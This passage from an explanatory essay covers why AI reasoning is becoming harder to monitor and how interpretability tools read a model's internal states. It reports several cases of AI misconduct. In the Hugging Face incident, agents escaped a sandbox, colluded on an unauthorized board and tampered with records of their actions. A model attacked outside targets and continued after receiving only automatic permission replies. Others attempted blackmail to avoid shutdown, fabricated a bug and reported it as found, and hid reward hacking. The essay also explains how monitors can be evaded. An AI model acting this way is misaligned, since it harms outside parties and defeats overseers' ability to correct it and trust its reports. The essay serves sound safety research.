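There is less evidence on other developers' models. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on that reasoning, but Astra has now caught up. Claude's scores have risen with scale, though not dramatically, and on one prompt Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported from the institute's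 pre-release testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI's explanation in September was mainly that Astra is more capable. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing." He gave three reasons:

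1. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

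The third reason fits the results well, because a model that can do more in a single forward pass has less need to write, and short chains of thought account for most of the fall. OpenAI also found that control over the reasoning and the ability to answer without it had risen together over a few generations of models. But much else changed between generations, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

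Critics argue that greater capability can't be the only cause. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* offers several arguments:

- The fall is larger than earlier trends would suggest, and apparently nobody predicted it.
- The March study found that reinforcement learning reduces control over the reasoning, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning.
- The fall is concentrated in tests where a model might have a reason to hide its thoughts, such as those involving destructive actions.
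- Astra has a new architecture.

The second argument is the strongest because it is based on a change in training that a general increase in ability doesn't obviously explain, and OpenAI confirms that Astra differs from its earlier models in this respect. A departure from a trend is weak evidence of its cause. The third argument is also doubtful, because tests of misconduct may need less written reasoning than mathematics does, and on some of them the gap mostly closes at longer lengths.

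Architecture attracted the most attention because of Astra's reported use of recurrent depth. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head." The same article notes that Pachocki and researchers from Redwood had helped write the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. OpenAI said it was quite confident that architecture didn't explain the increase in control, but control is only one part of monitorability.

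The training data might also have changed the model's behavior. Much of the recent text about AI discusses how developers read chains of thought, and a model trained on it could assume that someone is reading its own. This is a guess from the LessWrong post, and a developer could test it by training similar models with and without such text.

The remaining explanation is training pressure on the thoughts. OpenAI said it was fairly confident that nothing had directly graded Astra's reasoning significantly. The company had found accidental grading in earlier models, though Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, and Pachocki's first reason describes one way it could arise.

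In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) revisited the question by examining two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Pretraining that made a model better at predicting text increased what it could do without written reasoning, as did some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

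Each of the four explanations has some support, and the critics were right that capability was only part of the explanation. Architecture matters more here than OpenAI's public statements in September suggested. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

If greater ability is the main cause, the problem will get worse with each stronger model. A mistake in training would be easier to fix, which is the reason the LessWrong post gives for hoping that OpenAI is wrong about the cause. In its November study, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Pachocki is hopeful that developers can address this, perhaps by combining the written reasoning with signals from inside the network, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly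 limit AI progress.

### What the reasoning revealed in incidents

Controlled tests show how well a monitor works on problems designed for the test. Investigators have also read models' reasoning after real incidents, where nobody knew the answer in advance.

The most important case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

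METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the test answers, which would have been the more obvious motive. That distinction would be hard to draw from actions alone, because an agent might break into the same system and open the same files for either purpose. It also matters for prevention, because keeping answer keys somewhere safer wouldn't stop agents that are trying to find out what earns a high score.

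Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said it relied heavily on the chain of thought. The agents had been interested in tampering with the records of what they did, and some of those records described their actions inaccurately. He argues that agents able to reason at length without writing could have constructed an elaborate false account that left no trace in their written reasoning. Parv Mahajan, another investigator, called the legible reasoning extremely useful.

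Reading the reasoning after an incident doesn't prevent the incident. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and has replayed the records of the attack through the new system. In that replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI's engineers knew about the attack when they built the system. An incident in September tested the system more fairly. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

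These results can't be credited to the chain of thought alone, because the system also checks the model's internal activity and tool use, and an escape to the internet is visible in the model's actions.

The reasoning is more useful for judging whether a model knew that it was doing wrong. AISI built a simulation based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. In it, Astra faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't say whether using the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

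In the attempts that AISI examined for this, Astra always considered in its reasoning what it was allowed to attack, and it often went ahead anyway. It also often asked for permission, but sometimes continued after receiving only automatic replies, and in some cases it had recognized in its reasoning that they were automatic. Someone who saw only its actions might have concluded that Astra misunderstood its instructions.

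The same reasoning also provides a possible excuse for the attacks. Astra often wrote, correctly, that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the environment is simulated, the result is much less worrying. But models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so such remarks aren't reliable evidence that a model would behave well outside a test.

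### Misconduct that leaves no written trace

When a monitor counts misconduct by reading a model's reasoning, the count depends on what the model writes as well as on what it does. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees and had a monitor judge the model's behavior from its chain of thought. The monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI presents the lower count as evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol.

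That would follow if the monitor detected both models' violations equally well. If, to take a deliberately unfavorable assumption, it caught 80% of Sol's violations and only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and almost all of the improvement would disappear. However, serious violations in this test included deleting data and disabling monitoring systems, which tend to be visible in the model's actions. Some of Astra's improvement also appears in tests that judge only actions.

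The uncertainty is greater for behavior that takes place only in thought. In a sample of Sol's attempts at problems like those that preceded the Hugging Face attack, 43% included some speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with less than 4% for Astra. Astra may think about other agents less often, or it may just write down fewer of those thoughts. Its shorter reasoning makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

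Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, has the same problem. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed this suspicion in 41.1% of attempts at one level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. These figures count only the suspicions the models wrote down, so the true rates are probably higher. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not strong evidence of how well aligned the model is.

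Experimenters can estimate how much a monitor misses when they have planted a hint or can check whether a program cheats. In ordinary use, people may eventually discover a damaged file or an intrusion even if the monitor misses it, but they may not discover sandbagging. The model's only action is then a wrong answer, which looks like an honest mistake unless the model writes down why it gave that answer.

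## Reading thoughts inside the network

Even when a deliberate mistake and an honest one look the same in the text, they probably differ somewhere inside the network. If people could read a network's internal states, those states could serve as the readable steps, and a model would have fewer ways to leave out parts of its reasoning.

A network's internal states, called activations, are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A single number rarely means anything on its own, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that correspond to something recognizable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the length of a line of text.

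Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has long hoped that people can understand a network by working out what its parts do and how they connect. In an image-recognition network he and his colleagues studied, a feature for cars combined features for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. If a language model's plan to deceive is made of simpler parts in a similar way, an inspector might find the plan without relying on the model's own account. But the inspector would first need the activations translated into language, and the translation may be wrong.

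### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why it may be hard to train a translator. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating the many devices in a high-security vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault would show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

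A sequence of actions too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen. The predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the tampering in some form. People could add more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on an endless supply of sensors to protect the diamond from the AI itself.

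The obvious solution is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's activations. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so developers would train the reporter on those situations and hope it still answers honestly in others. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator answers from the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

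| Situation | In the training data | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off on camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering hides the theft | No | No | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter only when its answers differ from the human labels. Both reporters match every label in the first three rows, so they have the same loss, and more examples of the same kind won't change that. Labeling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage. If people mislabel 5 videos out of 1,000, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 995.

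Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator. They say the direct translator may be more natural, since the predictor already represents what is going on, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the videos are identical, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both. A reporter might still earn this reward without reporting the truth, by varying its answers with some irrelevant detail of the activations.

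The same difficulty affects probes trained on activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses such probes to look for patterns that point to the truth even when a model's output is false. A probe trained on statements that people have labeled true or false could learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true.

### Using the model's own vocabulary

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found readable internal states without using human labels. Working at Anthropic, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. The method has four steps:

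1. Run the model on a text and record the activations at one layer.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in those activations would change the activations at the end of the network, for the same token and all later ones.
3. Average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts. This removes effects that depend on a particular context and leaves the general tendency to say a word.
4. Use the average to convert any new activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

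Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens. With h for the activation, J for the averaged table and W for the numbers that the model itself uses to turn its final state into token scores:

token scores = W · normalize(J · h)

The result is a ranked list of tokens, most of them words or parts of words. When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in its middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In another test, the model was told to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The lists showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" over successive layers, while the model wrote only the sentence.

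### Editing an unwritten thought

A word in the list might still have no effect on the answer. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two words, such as "spider" and "ant", in the activations and left everything else unchanged. Soares had proposed the same editing test for written thoughts.

| Task | Unwritten thought | Replacement | Original output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
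| Legs on the animal that spins webs | spider | ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a rhyming couplet | fight | light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "small" in Chinese | big | long | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| Choose A or B after A turned out well | repeat | switch | A | B |

In the couplet, the model also changed the word before the rhyme, which suggests that it had planned the ending and chosen earlier words to fit. Across 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, replacing that step with a random one of the same type produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

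Replacing the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing the answer, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer. If the edit worked only because the pattern for "spider" contains a little of the pattern for "eight", and so inserted a different answer, both replacements should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also identified each middle step by a separate method and split its pattern into a readable part, which a few of the lens's words could express, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it for another concept's changed the answer to match in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the experimenters stopped the new concept from getting back into the readable part. Most of the influence on the answer therefore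 passed through the readable part.

The researchers compare these readable states to a global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small selection of the brain's information available to many otherwise separate processes. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but point to large differences from the brain, such as the model's lack of feedback loops that sustain a thought.

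Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, took no strong position on the comparison with the brain but tried to replicate the results on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports that the core claims held, but the effect on what the model reported was weak, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of an error or because Qwen is less capable. On factual questions with a middle step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so that test doesn't show that Qwen was using the middle step. The best evidence that these states control reasoning still comes from Anthropic's own models.

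### What happens outside the readable part

The readable states never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. About 25 tokens were typically active at once, and many of them overlapped in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

Variance measures how much the numbers vary, not how much they contribute to the model's reasoning, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the reasoning is hidden. A better guide is what the model can do without the readable states. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently also represented the passage's language in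 another form that the edit didn't change.

Sometimes information doesn't appear in the readable part until a task requires it. When the model continued a text with short lines, it ended each line at about the right length, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and the lens showed numbers. An edit that changed numbers in the forties to ones in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model ended its lines.

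They also removed the ten strongest tokens at each position. The heaviest version of this removal cut accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step, but the model did about as well as before on a multiple-choice exam and at judging the sentiment of a text. On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Writing apparently moves intermediate results out of these internal states and into the text, so a model that writes less may leave more for an inspector to find inside it.

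That is encouraging, but it applies to reasoning the model has to work out on the spot. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehavior could become so well practiced that it bypasses the readable part, as line length did. They don't claim that monitoring these states would be enough.

### Signs of misconduct

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed a set of words related to testing. After that, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

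The words about blackmail are good evidence that the model had recognized the opportunity, but the effect of removing its suspicion is less clear. Nanda points out that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which would have changed its later reasoning regardless of what it silently suspected.

In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed plans and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception. Another model had been trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it and to conceal that it did so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared inside this model even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but never in a comparison model.

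Nanda was impressed by this last result, but he warns that such artificial training can make a model think about one narrow subject all the time, so a real hidden goal might be harder to find. He also expects many false alarms. He would use the lens to suggest explanations for strange behavior, then look for other evidence.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study a new way of shaping a model's thoughts. They trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They tested it without interruptions, on cases where an agent had fabricated a bug and had to report its progress. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more common inside the model. When they removed those words from inside the model, the score rose to 0.22.

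This comes close to Soares's hope of training an AI's thoughts, although the examples came from a model rather than people. It also suggests a risk. If learning to say something can put it into the readable states, learning never to say it might remove it from them, even if the behavior continues.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't say how the three are related. Some researchers have therefore trained models to describe activations in ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues mention two designs. The first is a model that learns from examples to answer questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training makes the error as small as possible:

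error = distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one

The autoencoder doesn't need anyone to label the activations, since its reconstruction can be compared with the original. But a small error shows only that the text carries the information, not that its ordinary meaning is true. The two halves of the system could in principle develop a private code, much as a model could in its chain of thought. The question-answering design has the diamond-in-the-vault problem if people supply its training answers. Gurnee and colleagues warn that both kinds of method can produce descriptions that the activations don't support.

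Anthropic compared the lens with autoencoders by giving each to an AI agent that audits other models. According to Nanda, the lens did about as well as the autoencoders in some settings but was much worse at detecting reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. He doubts that this comparison measures accuracy reliably, because the answers counted as correct depended partly on the autoencoders. Both methods also rely on how the model represents words, so they could make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate.

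### Whether to demand that models write everything down

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, argued in July 2026 that developers should rely less on the chain of thought and invest more in reading internal states. He had just attended a workshop on monitoring, where some participants wanted to push models toward writing down all their reasoning. A few favored banning recurrent designs. His argument has three steps:

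1. A model does a great deal of computation when it reads a question, and more each time it writes a token.
2. The text can't record all of this, so a harmful computation could take place before the reasoning starts or alongside it.
3. Developers will therefore miss something unless they learn to read the internal states.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on whether the computation missing from the written reasoning is dangerous. METR's monitor caught nearly every use of a planted clue without a complete record of the computation, and anyone who accepts the necessity argument will expect the longest harmful plans to appear in the text. Workshop participants also told Potts that current models aren't good at hiding their reasoning. He was surprised that they relied on this, given how fast they expected AI to improve.

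Later events have partly supported each side. Potts bet that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had described their plans in their reasoning, and investigators relied heavily on that reasoning. But within weeks OpenAI released Astra, which had much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models had. Potts admits that an interpretability researcher could be expected to reach his conclusion, and that existing tools may not be good enough.

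In his commentary, Nanda describes reading internal states as a complement and backup to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he doesn't expect to work forever. But he warns that tools that map activations to words may stop working on models trained heavily in latent reasoning, whose internal states could drift away from human language. Nanda doesn't discuss Potts, but his warning is a good reason to keep some limits on such models even if one agrees with Potts, since they could make both the text and the internal states harder to read.

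### Which concepts people can read

The strong form of Yudkowsky's claim that AI concepts are alien now looks wrong for language models. Gurnee and colleagues found concepts for countries, animals, planned rhymes, danger and fraud, and changing several of them had the effect a person would expect. The lens could even show that the model had identified a protein's function from its raw sequence.

A tool that returns only words from the model's vocabulary can't reveal a concept that has no word, so its output is weak evidence about what else the network represents. The researchers couldn't make sense of some word lists and can't tell whether these contain noise or real concepts that people don't recognize. The lists from roughly the first third of the network were mostly unreadable. Edits to small numbers often failed, perhaps because the model's working representation of a number differs from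 its representation of the word for that number.

Most of the features that Gurnee and colleagues found outside the readable part deal with grammar and bookkeeping, which is more reassuring than finding many unknown ideas there. Some concepts may seem unreadable only because they lack a short name. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda and two junior researchers found that phrases such as "what does it mean" were active when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When they suppressed these phrases, Qwen more often missed the joke. For example, it took "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a larger vocabulary would make more of a network readable.

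Even when a model uses familiar concepts, its method may be unfamiliar. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had found the sum.

A familiar word can also be ambiguous. The lens finds what a model is inclined to say, so "safe" could mean that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. The lens can still reveal a judgment that the model leaves out of its answer. In one audit, Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results without saying so, while the lens showed "fake" and "injection". But the researchers could check those words because they already knew that the results were fabricated. Nobody could check "safe" in the same way if the tampering was too sophisticated for people to detect.
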